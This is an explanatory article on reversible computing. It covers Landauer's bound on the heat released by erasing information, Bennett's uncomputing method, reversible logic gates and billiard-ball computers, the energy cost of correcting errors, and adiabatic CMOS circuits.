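# Reversible computing and Landauer's bound on the energy cost of erasing information

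## What does Landauer's bound forbid, and how did Bennett avoid it?

Reversible computing is a way of building and programming computers so that no step destroys information. Destroying information gives off heat, and no improvement in hardware can bring that heat below a fixed minimum. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out this minimum in his 1961 paper *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*. He found that erasing one bit (a single value that may be 0 or 1) releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, Landauer's bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

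Present-day computers use vastly more energy than this on each operation, but the bound would eventually stop conventional machines from becoming more efficient. A computer that never erased anything could in principle go below it. Landauer doubted that such a computer could be useful. Twelve years later Charles Bennett, also at IBM, produced a theoretical design for one.

### Why erasure gives off heat

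Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a physical system might be in. If there are W of them, all equally likely, the entropy is k ln W. A memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 has twice as many possible arrangements as a cell that certainly holds 1. Resetting the cell to 1, whatever it held before, therefore halves the number of arrangements and lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so entropy must rise by at least k ln 2 somewhere else. Usually this happens through the release of heat into the surroundings, and at temperature T that much entropy corresponds to kT ln 2 of heat.

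Landauer also gave a mechanical version of the argument. A particle sits in one of two valleys separated by a hill, with the left valley representing 0 and the right representing 1. An operator who knows that the particle is on the left can push it over the hill and recover the energy of the push by braking it on the way down. An operator who knows that it is on the right can leave it alone. But a computer normally applies the same operation whatever the data are. Without friction, no fixed sequence of pushes can bring the particle to rest in the right-hand valley from either side, because the same sequence run in reverse would have to take a particle from a single starting condition to two different places, which the laws of mechanics do not permit. Friction makes such a sequence possible because the particle can lose its excess energy to the surroundings and settle.

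The same argument applies to deliberate deletion and to any other step that can reach the same state from more than one earlier state. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so if it discards its inputs, an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. With random inputs, two bits of uncertainty shrink to about 0.81, and the gate has to release at least 0.82kT of heat. A step, or a whole machine, is logically reversible if every state has at most one possible predecessor.

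Landauer saw that a machine could avoid merging states by saving extra information at every step, but he did not think this would make a useful computer. The saved data would clutter the memory, and a program of unlimited length would need unlimited memory. The designer would also have to know in advance how many operations a program would perform, to supply enough blank cells. Setting those cells to zero before the run is itself an erasure, so the machine would release the heat when the program was loaded instead of when it ran.

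### Compute, copy, retrace

In 1973, Bennett's *Logical Reversibility of Computation* answered this objection with a machine that clears its own leftover data. Bennett started from the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape divided into squares, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite list of rules. Ordinary Turing machines constantly merge states. Bennett showed how to add two blank tapes to any such machine, the first for a history of the computation and the second for a copy of the answer.

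The new machine first carries out the same steps as the old one, and after each step it writes the number of the rule it just used on the history tape. The latest entry always identifies the previous state, so two different states never lead to the same one. When the answer is ready, the machine stops recording and copies the answer to the output tape. It then runs backward, reading the last rule number, undoing that rule, blanking the entry and moving to the one before, until the history tape is empty and the working tape again holds the original input.

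| Moment | Working tape | History tape | Output tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | input | blank | blank |
| After computing | output | history | blank |
| After copying | output | history | output |
| After retracing | input | blank | output |

This retracing is now called uncomputing. It works because the history, unlike a tape of random digits, is entirely determined by the computation that produced it. A machine can therefore remove the history by running that computation in reverse, instead of resetting the tape regardless of its contents. The machine has to copy the answer first, because retracing turns the answer on the working tape back into the input.

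The copying needs no history of its own because it can be undone. Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, writes it as an addition that changes y to y + x, where x is the data and y is the receiving register. Subtracting x then restores y exactly. If y starts at zero, it ends as a copy of x. Overwriting y with x would destroy y's old contents and count as erasure.

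The machine has to keep the input because different inputs can give the same output. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 both give 4, so a machine that kept only the 4 would reach the same final state from two different starting states. When the output determines the input, Bennett's seven-stage procedure can end with the output alone, but it needs a second program that computes the input from the output. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, point out that this second program may be far slower than the first. For one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, no efficient reversible method can get rid of the input.

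### The price in steps and storage

Suppose the original machine takes ν steps and produces an output λ symbols long. Bennett's version takes 4ν + 4λ + 5 steps. The 4ν term arises because he splits each original step into two, one that reads and writes and one that moves the head, and the machine performs each once forward and once backward. Measured in original steps, the work roughly doubles. The history tape needs ν + 1 squares.

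For a job that takes 1,000,000 steps, uses 1,000 squares and outputs 100 symbols, the reversible machine needs 4,000,405 steps, which is tolerable. But the history fills 1,000,001 squares, about a thousand times the memory of the original job.

Bennett's remedy was to divide the computation into segments. The machine runs the first segment, saves a checkpoint (a copy of the computation's complete state), retraces the segment to blank its history, and reuses the history tape for the next segment. At the end it holds the answer and the checkpoints. To clear the checkpoints, which are also garbage, it copies the answer elsewhere and runs the entire segmented computation in reverse. It has then performed every original step twice forward and twice backward, so the time doubles again, not counting the time spent reading and writing checkpoints.

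Shorter segments need less history but leave more checkpoints. The best compromise is about √(ν/s) segments, which requires about 2√(νs) squares of temporary storage, half for history and half for checkpoints. In the example, about 32 segments reduce the storage from a million squares to about 63,000, but the computation takes about eight million steps. Nesting segments within segments saves even more memory but takes even longer.

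Landauer came to agree with Bennett, writing in *Information Is Physical* (1991) that a computer has no unavoidable energy requirement per step. In *Zig Zag Path to Understanding* (1994), he attributed the unavoidable penalty to discarding information and remarked that all the first answers in the field had been misleading.

### Speed against energy

A reversible program saves no energy if the hardware running it wastes that energy anyway, so Bennett also had to argue that some physical process could carry out the steps while dissipating almost no energy. He proposed what he later called a Brownian computer, in which random thermal motion jostles the parts from one logical state to the next and high energy barriers block every transition that the program does not allow.

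If nothing pushes such a machine forward, it steps backward as often as forward. The distance covered by a random walk grows only with the square root of the time, so a computation of ν steps needs about ν² moves to finish, or about a trillion moves for a million steps. The machine then stays at the answer only briefly, and Condon and colleagues put the chance of finding the machine there at about one in ν.

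Bennett found that when each forward step dissipates an energy ε well below kT, the machine drifts toward the answer at about rε/kT steps per second, where r is the rate at which forward steps occur. Halving the speed halves the energy dissipated per step, which can be made as small as desired but reaches zero only at zero speed. Above kT, dissipating more energy adds less speed, because backward steps have nearly vanished and the speed can only approach r. The final step has to dissipate somewhat more to keep the machine at the answer once it arrives. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, gives a formula by which, for ε = 0.01kT, an extra 7.6kT or so holds the machine there 95% of the time.

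With that value of ε, the 4,000,405 steps of the earlier example dissipate about 40,000kT in all. An ordinary machine that erased one bit at each of its million steps would have to dissipate at least 693,000kT. The reversible machine dissipates about a seventeenth of that minimum, but it advances at a hundredth of the rate r and takes four times as many steps.

Bennett argued that an ordinary, irreversible program run on the same slow hardware would still face Landauer's bound. When a Brownian machine slips backward through a merged state, which has more than one possible predecessor, it may take the wrong branch and enter states the computation never passed through. These states typically outnumber those on the true path by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so a weakly driven machine would spend nearly all its time in them. To keep the machine on course, the driving energy must exceed about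 kT ln m per step, where m is the average number of possible predecessors. This minimum is kT ln 2 for a machine that discards about one bit per step (m = 2) and zero for a reversible machine (m = 1).

Bennett's example from nature is RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies a gene from DNA into a strand of RNA. It moves along the DNA, adding one matching unit (a nucleotide) at a time and releasing a small molecule, pyrophosphate, with each. The whole process can run in reverse. In bacteria, the enzyme adds about 30 nucleotides a second and dissipates about 20kT on each. Bennett calculated that with the raw materials only 10% above their equilibrium concentration, the enzyme would take 11 steps forward for every 10 back and dissipate only about 0.1kT per net step. Running this slowly has a drawback, because chemical mistakes accumulate with every move, including moves that cancel out. At 0.1kT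 per net step, an enzyme that errs once in 10,000 moves would make about one error per thousand nucleotides copied.

Cells do not uncompute their RNA. They could in principle take each strand back to its gene and remove it nucleotide by nucleotide, checking each against the DNA. Instead, other enzymes break it up without checking, which is faster but wastes about kT ln 4, or 1.4kT, per nucleotide. That loss is small compared with the 20kT used to copy each nucleotide.

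### Does erasure really waste energy?

Logical irreversibility is distinct from thermodynamic irreversibility, though textbook accounts often conflate them. A process is thermodynamically reversible if its total entropy increase can be made as small as desired, usually by running it slowly. Condon and colleagues stress that a process can be logically reversible without being thermodynamically reversible, and vice versa, and they illustrate this with a piston.

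A single particle in a cylinder represents 1 when it is in the top half and 0 when it is in the bottom half, and the two are equally likely. A piston slowly presses down until only the bottom half is left. The bit is now 0 whatever it was before, so this is an erasure, and it turns kT ln 2 of work into heat. But if the piston then slowly withdraws, the particle pushes against it and returns the same amount of work, drawing the heat back in from the surroundings. The second law restricts entropy production, which is the entropy that the released heat adds to the surroundings minus the entropy that the system loses. During the compression both are k ln 2, so the entropy production is zero.

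This example is consistent with Landauer's bound on heat, because the heat did leave the cylinder. But it does not follow that the energy is lost for good.

The example is of limited use for practical computing, as Bennett had already explained, because a bit inside a running program is seldom random. The input and the program fix its value. In his 1982 review, Bennett considered the same slow erasure applied to a bit whose value is already known. When the barrier between the two states drops, the system spreads from one state into both without doing any work, like a gas escaping into a vacuum. Squeezing it back into one state then takes kT ln 2 of work, and no fall in the data's entropy offsets this. A circuit that treats all data alike cannot avoid the loss, although an operation tailored to the known value could.

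Condon and colleagues describe a related loss between separate parts of a machine. Two people, Alice and Bob, hold copies of the same random bit and cannot communicate. Alice resets hers. This merges no states of the combined system, because Bob's copy still shows what Alice's was. But Alice cannot use Bob's copy, so she must release the full kT ln 2 as heat, and total entropy rises. Uncomputing avoids this loss by bringing the related data together and using one to cancel the other.

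In a 2003 paper, Bennett replied to philosophers who thought Landauer's principle false or empty. John Earman and John Norton had described a device with memory that appears to violate the second law by extracting work from a single molecule in a box. The device records whether the molecule is on the left or the right, runs one of two subroutines to extract the work, and returns to the start. Each subroutine is reversible on its own, and neither seems to erase anything random. Bennett pointed out that both subroutines jump back to the same first instruction, which therefore has two possible predecessors. The device must use up the work it gained to carry out this merging.

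Orly Shenker had objected that a deterministic computer follows only one chain of states, so no paths merge. Bennett answered that an operation capable of merging two paths wastes energy even when only one of them was possible, for the reason given above about known bits. He thought the single chain showed instead that the program could be rewritten in reversible steps. Earman and Norton raised another objection, that the principle follows from the second law and so cannot be used to defend it. Bennett agreed that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the law, but defended it as a way of teaching which operations must dissipate energy.

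### The cost of letting the machine wander

Norton (2013), in *Brownian Computation Is Thermodynamically Irreversible*, later objected to the Brownian computer itself, comparing its start to a gas rushing into an empty chamber through a punctured partition. The machine is certain to begin in its first state, but once released it may be in any of n states. Its entropy has then risen by k ln n with no work done in return, and resetting the machine for another run requires reversing that spread. A trap that holds the machine at the answer adds more entropy, as does any push along the way. Norton concludes that Bennett should have tracked entropy rather than energy.

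Norton seems to be right about the definition. Strasberg, Cerrillo and colleagues (2015), in *Thermodynamics of stochastic Turing machines*, modelled a general reversible computer of this type mathematically, and their result partly supports each side. They found that the rate of entropy production can be made arbitrarily small, but the total still grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. A review, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), supports Norton's position. Norton (2014), in *On Brownian computation*, proposes a modified procedure that comes much closer to reversibility.

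These amounts are small, however. For a million steps, k ln n is about 13.8k, equivalent to erasing 20 bits, whereas the ordinary machine in the earlier comparison erased a million. Any push strong enough to give a useful speed creates far more entropy than that. Norton's objection shows that some dissipation is unavoidable, but nearly all of the saving remains.

Another of Norton's arguments would be a more serious objection if it holds. He maintains that a machine which must complete each step before starting the next has to create more than k ln 2 of entropy per step, simply to overcome thermal fluctuations. Machines driven step by step by an outside control would then gain nothing from reversible logic. Bennett instead counts such machines among those whose dissipation per step falls toward zero as they slow down.

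If Bennett is right, Landauer's bound requires a computer to release heat only for the data it finally discards, however many steps it took to process them. A machine that runs the million-step job repeatedly on new inputs can uncompute all its intermediate results. It cannot uncompute the old inputs, and Condon and colleagues note that it must dissipate energy to erase them when it writes new ones in their place. An input in the example fills at most 1,000 squares. If each square holds one random bit, erasing a full input releases at least 693kT per run, a thousandth of what the ordinary machine must release. The machine could keep its old inputs instead, but its memory would eventually fill, and erasing them then would release at least as much heat.

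## Can logic gates work without losing information, and what do errors cost?

Bennett's reversible machine was a Turing machine, but engineers build computers from logic gates, and most ordinary gates lose information. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Chip designers like it because NAND gates alone can compute any logical function. With random inputs, the gate loses about 1.189 of its two input bits, so it must release at least 0.82kT of heat, the same minimum as the AND gate described earlier.

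A gate loses less information if it outputs one of its inputs along with its result. Tang, Ray and Crutchfield (2026), in *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation*, simulated a superconducting circuit that takes in x and y and outputs NAND(x, y) and y. When y is 1, the first output is the opposite of x, so no information is lost. When y is 0, the first output is 1 whatever x is, so the circuit loses x. The average loss is half a bit, which sets a minimum energy use of 0.347kT. The simulated circuits typically used 10 to 100 times as much.

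### The Toffoli and Fredkin gates

A gate that keeps both inputs need not lose information. The Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs, passes the first two signals through unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third signal starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and if it starts at 1, it ends as their NAND. Applying the gate twice restores the original signals, so the gate is its own inverse.

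Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, in *Conservative Logic* (1982), built their theory on another three-signal gate, now known as the Fredkin gate. It has one control signal and two data signals. If the control is 1, the data signals go straight through, and if it is 0, they swap places. The control itself comes out unchanged. (Many later texts have the signals swap when the control is 1.)

To compute a AND b, a designer feeds a into the control, b into the first data line and a constant 0 into the second. When a is 1, b stays on the first line. When a is 0, b crosses to the second line and the constant 0 takes its place.

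| a | b | Control output: a | First data output: a AND b | Second data output: (NOT a) AND b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows have four different outputs, so the outputs always determine the inputs. This requires a constant input and leaves two lines of garbage. With the constants 1 and 0 on the data lines, the same gate outputs NOT a and a second copy of a, so it can also invert and copy signals.

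Unlike the Toffoli gate, the Fredkin gate always outputs as many 1s as it receives. Fredkin and Toffoli called such logic conservative. A conservative circuit only routes signals and never creates or destroys them, much as physical processes move energy around without changing the total. A wire therefore cannot simply branch in two, and copying a signal requires a gate and a supply of constant inputs.

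A designer can convert any conventional circuit into an equivalent conservative one by replacing its gates one at a time. When Fredkin and Toffoli did this for a small adding circuit, the result took five times as long to produce each sum. A version designed from scratch needed only a seventh as many lines for constants and garbage.

### Clearing the garbage

Replacing gates one at a time with reversible ones produces garbage bits roughly in proportion to the number of gates. That number can be very large, because almost every function of m input bits needs a circuit whose size grows exponentially with m.

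The solution is a hardware form of Bennett's method of computing, copying and retracing. According to Bennett, Fredkin discovered it independently. The designer follows the circuit with its mirror image, with the inverse gates in reverse order, and places Fredkin gates between the two halves to copy the answer onto fresh lines. The second half turns the garbage back into the original constants, which the next computation can reuse.

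The circuit leaves only the answer, its complement and the m-bit input. The complement appears because the circuit must conserve 1s. Discarding the input dissipates roughly mkT, however many gates the circuit contains. Fredkin and Toffoli compared this with dissipation on the order of 2^m kT for a circuit that discards all its garbage. For a 30-bit input, the two figures are about 30kT and a billion kT.

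### A computer made of billiard balls

To show that ordinary mechanics could carry out this kind of logic, Fredkin and Toffoli described a computer made of identical hard balls moving without friction over a square grid. Each ball travels one grid unit per time step and has a radius of 1/√2 units. With this radius, balls that collide at right angles still reach grid points on schedule. A ball at a given point and time represents 1, and an empty point represents 0.

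Logic happens where two paths meet, at what the authors called an interaction gate. If p and q say whether a ball arrives on each path, the gate has four exits:

- two deflected paths, each of which carries a ball only if p and q are both 1, because the balls then bounce off each other;
- the straight path of the first ball, which carries p AND (NOT q);
- the straight path of the second ball, which carries (NOT p) AND q.

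Balls can leave the gate's four exits in only four patterns, one for each combination of inputs, so the gate loses no information. Fixed mirrors serve as the wiring by turning balls, shifting them sideways, delaying them and letting paths cross. A few collisions make a Fredkin gate, so any conservative circuit can be built as an arrangement of mirrors. In Bennett's example, a box tests whether a five-bit number is prime. The number enters as a row of balls and gaps followed by the pattern 01, and it comes out unchanged, followed by 10 if it is prime and 01 if it is not.

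The billiard-ball computer proves that frictionless, reversible dynamics can support general-purpose computing. Unlike the Brownian computer, it runs at a steady speed without dissipating energy, and a longer computation needs no more energy than a short one. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that even a single point bouncing inside a fixed region of the plane is enough for general-purpose computing.

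### What noise does to the balls

All of this assumes perfect balls and mirrors. Fredkin and Toffoli listed four questions about computing without dissipation but did not try to answer the last, whether the slightest noise would grow until it made the results meaningless. Conventional circuits avoid this problem by giving each signal far more energy than kT and repeatedly restoring it to a standard level, which removes small deviations but also turns energy into heat. Fredkin and Toffoli thought superconducting systems showed that signals could be isolated from thermal motion. In 1978 they had also proposed a low-loss circuit of transistors and inductors.

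According to Bennett's 1982 review, small errors would quickly disrupt a billiard-ball computer. Because the balls are round, a small error in position or direction roughly doubles with each collision. Quantum uncertainty alone would give the balls an initial error of about one part in 10¹⁵. Fifty doublings multiply an error by about 10¹⁵, so the paths would become unpredictable after a few dozen collisions. Even with perfect balls and a perfect start, the changing gravitational pull of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomize the motion within a few hundred collisions.

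Square balls that never rotated would keep errors from growing exponentially, but there are no square atoms, and large square objects would lose some energy as heat at each collision. Bennett considered stiff square molecules held in line by an electric field, and found that they would probably lose energy to vibrations in the mirrors. The practical alternative is to correct the balls' paths every few collisions, which dissipates energy, though perhaps much less than the balls' kinetic energy.

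Bennett preferred machines that stay in contact with a heat bath and use its random motion, like the Brownian computer described earlier. One of his designs was a clockwork Turing machine with loosely fitting parts. Each part can rattle a little, but its neighbours stop it from moving far until the program requires it to move. Noise therefore moves the machine back and forth along the correct path but not off it.

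This protection is complete only if the parts are perfectly rigid. In a chemical version, molecules occasionally cross a barrier that should have stopped them. Higher barriers or lower temperatures can, in principle, make such errors as rare as desired. When cells copy DNA, they also reduce errors with an enzyme that goes back over the new strand and removes units that do not match. Bennett pointed out that this proofreading is logically irreversible and that cells use energy to drive it strongly forward.

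### Why correcting an error costs energy

Suppose a machine stores each bit as three copies and resets all three to the majority value. The patterns 000, 001, 010 and 100 all become 000, so the original pattern can't be recovered from the result. A reversible machine could instead compare the copies, record which one is wrong and then flip it, but the record of the error would remain after the repair.

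Uncomputing cannot remove the record of corrected errors, because the errors come from outside the computation and reversing a correction would only restore the error. The machine must eventually erase the record or run out of room for it, so even a reversible computer is subject to Landauer's bound when there is noise.

Levitin and Toffoli, in *Thermodynamic cost of reversible computing* (2007), showed that the minimum heat per step equals the temperature multiplied by the entropy that errors add. If a bit flips with probability ε, that entropy is −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits. For an error rate of one in a million per bit per step, the entropy is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ bits, so the minimum heat is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ kT ln 2 per bit per step, nearly 50,000 times less than the minimum for erasing a random bit. Each error accounts for about 21 bits, because recording it means identifying one fault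 among roughly a million opportunities.

The total energy dissipated in correcting errors depends heavily on how much memory is exposed to noise. If only one bit per step had this error rate, the 4,000,405 steps of the earlier example would dissipate about 59kT, which is negligible. If every square of the million-square history tape had it, with one bit per square, the total would be about 59 million kT, some 85 times the 693,000kT that the ordinary machine must dissipate for its erasures. The ordinary machine would also have errors to correct, but its 1,000 squares would add only about 15,000kT. A reversible computer that keeps a long history therefore needs idle memory with a much lower error rate than this.

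Running faster can also increase the energy lost. Levitin and Toffoli used the quantum limit on how quickly a system with a given energy can change state. They found that, for a fixed error rate, the energy lost per step is at least proportional to speed, so heat per second grows at least as the square of the speed. For a single quantum bit making a billion steps a second with the same error rate, this loss is about 3 × 10⁻³¹ joules per step. The entropy of the errors already requires about 6 × 10⁻²⁶ joules at room temperature, so the loss from speed matters only for far faster machines.

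Quantum computers rely on constant error correction, so they must also spend energy erasing information about errors. In *Energetic Costs of Subspace Quantum Error Correction*, Czartowski and Binder (2026) found no fundamental minimum energy for the gates themselves, but clearing the record of detected errors takes work of at least kT times the record's entropy (measured in natural units). A machine that erases each check result separately may need more work. In the three-copy example, one check could compare the first and second copies, and another the second and third. A fault in the second copy triggers both checks, so their results are correlated, and erasing them separately makes no use of that correlation. With one error per million, separate erasure raises the minimum from about 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ bits per step.

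### Running out of blank bits

A machine that starts with a large stock of blank bits and uses them up as errors occur cannot avoid erasure for long if the blank bits are also exposed to noise. Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues proved this in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* (1996) for a model in which every gate is reversible, every wire flips with a fixed probability p at each time step, and all inputs, including blanks, are present at the start.

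Their proof tracks the information in the circuit, defined as the number of wires minus the entropy of their contents in bits. Reversible gates leave this quantity unchanged. Each round of noise multiplies it by at most (1 − 2p)², so it shrinks exponentially. If p is one in a million, a million wires hold less than one bit of information after about 3.5 million steps. Squaring the number of wires, to a trillion, only doubles the number of steps.

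A useful circuit must therefore have a size exponential in its depth, the number of steps from input to output. Otherwise its answer is nearly random whatever the input. Aharonov and colleagues also showed that exponential size is enough when the noise is weak. Their construction starts with 3^d copies of each bit for a computation of d steps. At each step it takes majority votes among groups of three, leaving a third as many copies. For 20 steps, that is about 3.5 billion initial copies of every bit. Circuits of more reasonable size, growing as a power of the input length, can solve only the problems in a class called NC¹, for which a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough.

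The limit disappears if the circuit receives fresh constant bits during the computation. These bits absorb the entropy of the errors, but a machine must erase them before reusing them. Aharonov and colleagues noted that the limit also disappears if noise affects only gates and not waiting wires, because blank bits then stay blank until the circuit uses them.

How long a quantum computer can run without fresh bits also depends on the kind of noise. In *Quantum Refrigerator*, Ben Or, Gottesman and Hassidim (2013) found that the logarithmic limit applies to noise that makes every state more random. Some noise instead pulls bits toward a particular state, as when an excited atom decays. A computer can use this decay to refresh its own bits and keep running for a time exponential in their number. Landauer's bound still holds, because the surroundings absorb the entropy that the bits lose.

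Taati (2021), in *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything*, extended the 1996 result to grids of cells that all update at once by the same local rule. With noise on every cell, a region n cells across becomes indistinguishable from random after a number of steps proportional to log n. The majority-vote construction does not help here, because the number of cells that can influence a given cell grows too slowly to supply the copies it needs. Taati left open whether a machine that works on only a few bits at a time, such as a reversible Turing machine, could compute reliably for much longer. It also remained open how much irreversibility reliable computing requires at a given noise level.

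## How do reversible chips save energy, and what have they achieved?

Engineers have built reversible circuits from the same kind of transistors as ordinary processors. These circuits mostly save the energy that an ordinary chip loses whenever a wire changes between 0 and 1, which is much more than the kT ln 2 in Landauer's bound.

### Charging a wire slowly

Nearly all chips use CMOS technology, in which transistors act as switches. They connect each wire to the supply voltage V to represent a 1, or to ground to represent a 0. The wire and the transistors attached to it hold charge, so together they behave like a capacitor with capacitance C. Raising the wire to V draws CV² of energy from the supply. Half of this is stored on the wire, and the other half turns into heat in the resistance of the switch. When the wire returns to 0, the stored half also turns into heat. Each change therefore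 turns about ½CV², called the switching energy, into heat, regardless of the switch's resistance.

The loss arises because the switch connects two points at very different voltages. Adiabatic switching replaces the fixed supply with one whose voltage rises gradually, so the wire's voltage stays close to the supply's throughout. If the rise takes a time t, the current is CV/t. A current I through a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R, so the energy lost during the rise is (CV/t)² × R × t, which simplifies to (RC/t)CV². This formula holds when t is much longer than RC, the time scale on which the wire charges through the switch. When the supply voltage falls just as gradually, the charge flows back into the supply.

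Suppose a wire has a capacitance of 10 femtofarads (10⁻¹⁴ farads), the supply reaches 0.7 volts, and the switch has a resistance of 1,000 ohms. The switching energy is 2,450 attojoules (an attojoule, or aJ, is 10⁻¹⁸ joules). RC is 10 picoseconds, so a ramp of 1 nanosecond is 100 times longer and loses only 49 aJ, a fiftieth as much. But 49 aJ is about 17,000 times Landauer's bound at room temperature, and 2,450 aJ is about 850,000 times the bound, so chips could become thousands of times more efficient without reaching it.

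The gradually changing power supply is called a power clock because it also sets the circuit's timing. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) simulates circuits in which each gate computes its output as the supply rises, holds it, returns the charge as the supply falls, and then waits. Four power clocks, spaced a quarter of a cycle apart, pass data from one stage to the next.

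### Why the logic still has to be reversible

Erasing a bit in an adiabatic circuit can waste far more energy than Landauer's bound requires. Thornton (2026) explains why in *RENESIS*, a paper about software for designing these circuits. To discharge a wire gradually, a circuit has to connect it to a power clock that is at the same voltage at that moment. The right connection depends on whether the wire holds a 1 or a 0, so another part of the circuit must still contain that value, or the data needed to recompute it, to control the switch. If no such record remains, the circuit can only connect the wire to ground whatever its value, and a wire at 0.7 volts then loses all its stored energy at once.

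In the example, this wastes the full 2,450 aJ. The operator in Landauer's two-valley argument had the same problem. Thornton concludes that reversible logic becomes useful about six orders of magnitude before Landauer's bound matters.

Adiabatic circuits can be built from operations other than Toffoli and Fredkin gates. Michael Frank, who has worked on reversible chips since the 1990s, argues in *Back to the Future* (2018) that many other operations are reversible in the right context. For instance, "charge this wire if x is 1" can be undone if the wire always starts uncharged, but it loses information if the wire might already hold a charge.

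Many designs are only partly adiabatic. In the type that Łukowski and colleagues studied, called positive feedback adiabatic logic, each gate's own outputs control the return of charge. The return path closes once the voltage falls below the threshold the transistor needs to conduct, and the remaining charge later drains to ground. With a threshold of 0.2 volts, the wire in the example could waste 200 aJ this way, however slow the ramp. In simulations, the team also found a loss they had not seen described before, in which each gate partly charges the output that should stay at 0, then dumps that charge.

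Even so, the simulated gates used up to about five times less energy than ordinary ones. A companion study, *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026), found savings of up to 3.83 times for single gates and 5.3 times for an adder, though the energy use of the ordinary adder was an estimate.

### Leakage and the best speed

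Slowing the ramp reduces losses only up to a point, because transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and a slower operation gives them more time to leak. If the wire in the example leaks one nanowatt, the losses are as follows.

| Ramp time | Lost in the ramp | Lost to leakage | Total | Chips needed for the same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ns | 49 aJ | 1 aJ | 50 aJ | 1 |
| 2 ns | 24.5 aJ | 2 aJ | 26.5 aJ | 2 |
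| 7 ns | 7 aJ | 7 aJ | 14 aJ | 7 |
| 14 ns | 3.5 aJ | 14 aJ | 17.5 aJ | 14 |
| 70 ns | 0.7 aJ | 70 aJ | 70.7 aJ | 70 |

The total loss is lowest when the two losses are equal, here at 7 nanoseconds. Transistors that leak less would lower the minimum and move it to a slower speed, but they usually have a higher threshold voltage, which traps more charge. Łukowski and colleagues found that low-threshold transistors saved energy above about 100 MHz, while standard ones did better below that frequency.

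The last column shows how a designer can make up for the lost speed. Ignoring leakage, halving the clock rate halves both the energy per operation and the number of operations per second, so each chip uses a quarter of the power. Two such chips do the same work as the original with half the power but twice the hardware. Running two ordinary chips at half speed saves no power unless the designer also lowers their voltage, because their switching energy does not depend on speed.

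With leakage included, two chips use 53% of the original power and seven use 28%, but fourteen use 35%. The best number of chips also depends on whether electricity or chips cost more, and buying seven times the hardware is an expensive way to cut the power bill by 72%.

This approach works only for jobs that many processors can share. Quanta Magazine (2025) calls AI the most promising application for that reason, and says slow, cool chips could sit closer together. Thornton thinks reversible logic is unlikely to be used for a general-purpose processor. He suggests using it for repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy, while conventional logic handles control.

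### The power clock and the extra circuitry

The power clock has to store the returned energy and supply it again on the next cycle, which usually requires a resonant circuit containing an inductor (a coil). A resonator loses about 2π/Q of its stored energy in each cycle, where Q is its quality factor. In their early-2000s proposal, *Design & feasibility study for practical adiabatic logic*, Frank and Xie wrote that conventional electronic resonators had a Q only in the tens. They called losses in the power supply the commercial "deal-killer" for every adiabatic design up to that time.

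At a Q of 30, a resonator loses about a fifth of its energy each cycle. For the wire in the example, that is roughly 510 aJ, five times what the rising and falling ramps lose together. Frank and Xie proposed tiny vibrating mechanical parts instead, which would lose about 1.5 aJ at a Q of 10,000.

Published savings often leave out the energy lost in generating the power clock. Thornton's software counts only the energy that the logic takes from the clock, and he warns that an inefficient generator could cancel the saving. Łukowski and colleagues designed a realistic oscillator and used it to run a simple gate at 3 GHz. The gate's energy use was within 2% of what it was with an ideal supply. The gate therefore tolerates an imperfect waveform, but the oscillator also needs power to make up for its internal losses.

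Adiabatic logic also needs more circuitry. Most designs carry every signal on two complementary wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. One wire of each pair charges and discharges in every cycle, even if the data have not changed. An ordinary wire that changes once in ten cycles loses an average of 245 aJ per cycle, while the adiabatic pair loses 98 aJ. This reduces the adiabatic advantage from fiftyfold to two and a half times, before counting any loss in the power clock.

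Better design software can recover some of this. Thornton's program converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible adiabatic one and chooses among versions by their estimated energy use. Further optimization improved 15 of 19 test circuits that were not used to develop the program. The median result used 9% less energy than the program's default version.

### From the 1978 proposal to fully adiabatic CMOS

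Boyd Watkins at Philco-Ford investigated partly adiabatic circuits as early as 1967. Fredkin and Toffoli's 1978 proposal connected the idea with reversible computing, and Charles Seitz's group at Caltech developed related circuits in the 1980s. In *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS*, Frank, Brocato and colleagues (2020) judge the work up to 1992 incomplete because the designs either had some sudden energy losses or did not show how to perform a general sequence of operations.

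Saed Younis and Thomas Knight at MIT solved both problems in 1993 with a design called charge recovery logic, but it left some wires disconnected from any supply for part of the cycle. The voltage on a disconnected wire drifts, and reconnecting the wire causes a sudden loss of energy. In the example, a drift of 0.1 volts would waste 50 aJ, as much as the entire ramp. In 1994, Younis described a version meant to keep the wires connected, but it needed 24 ramp times for each clock cycle and still left a few wires disconnected.

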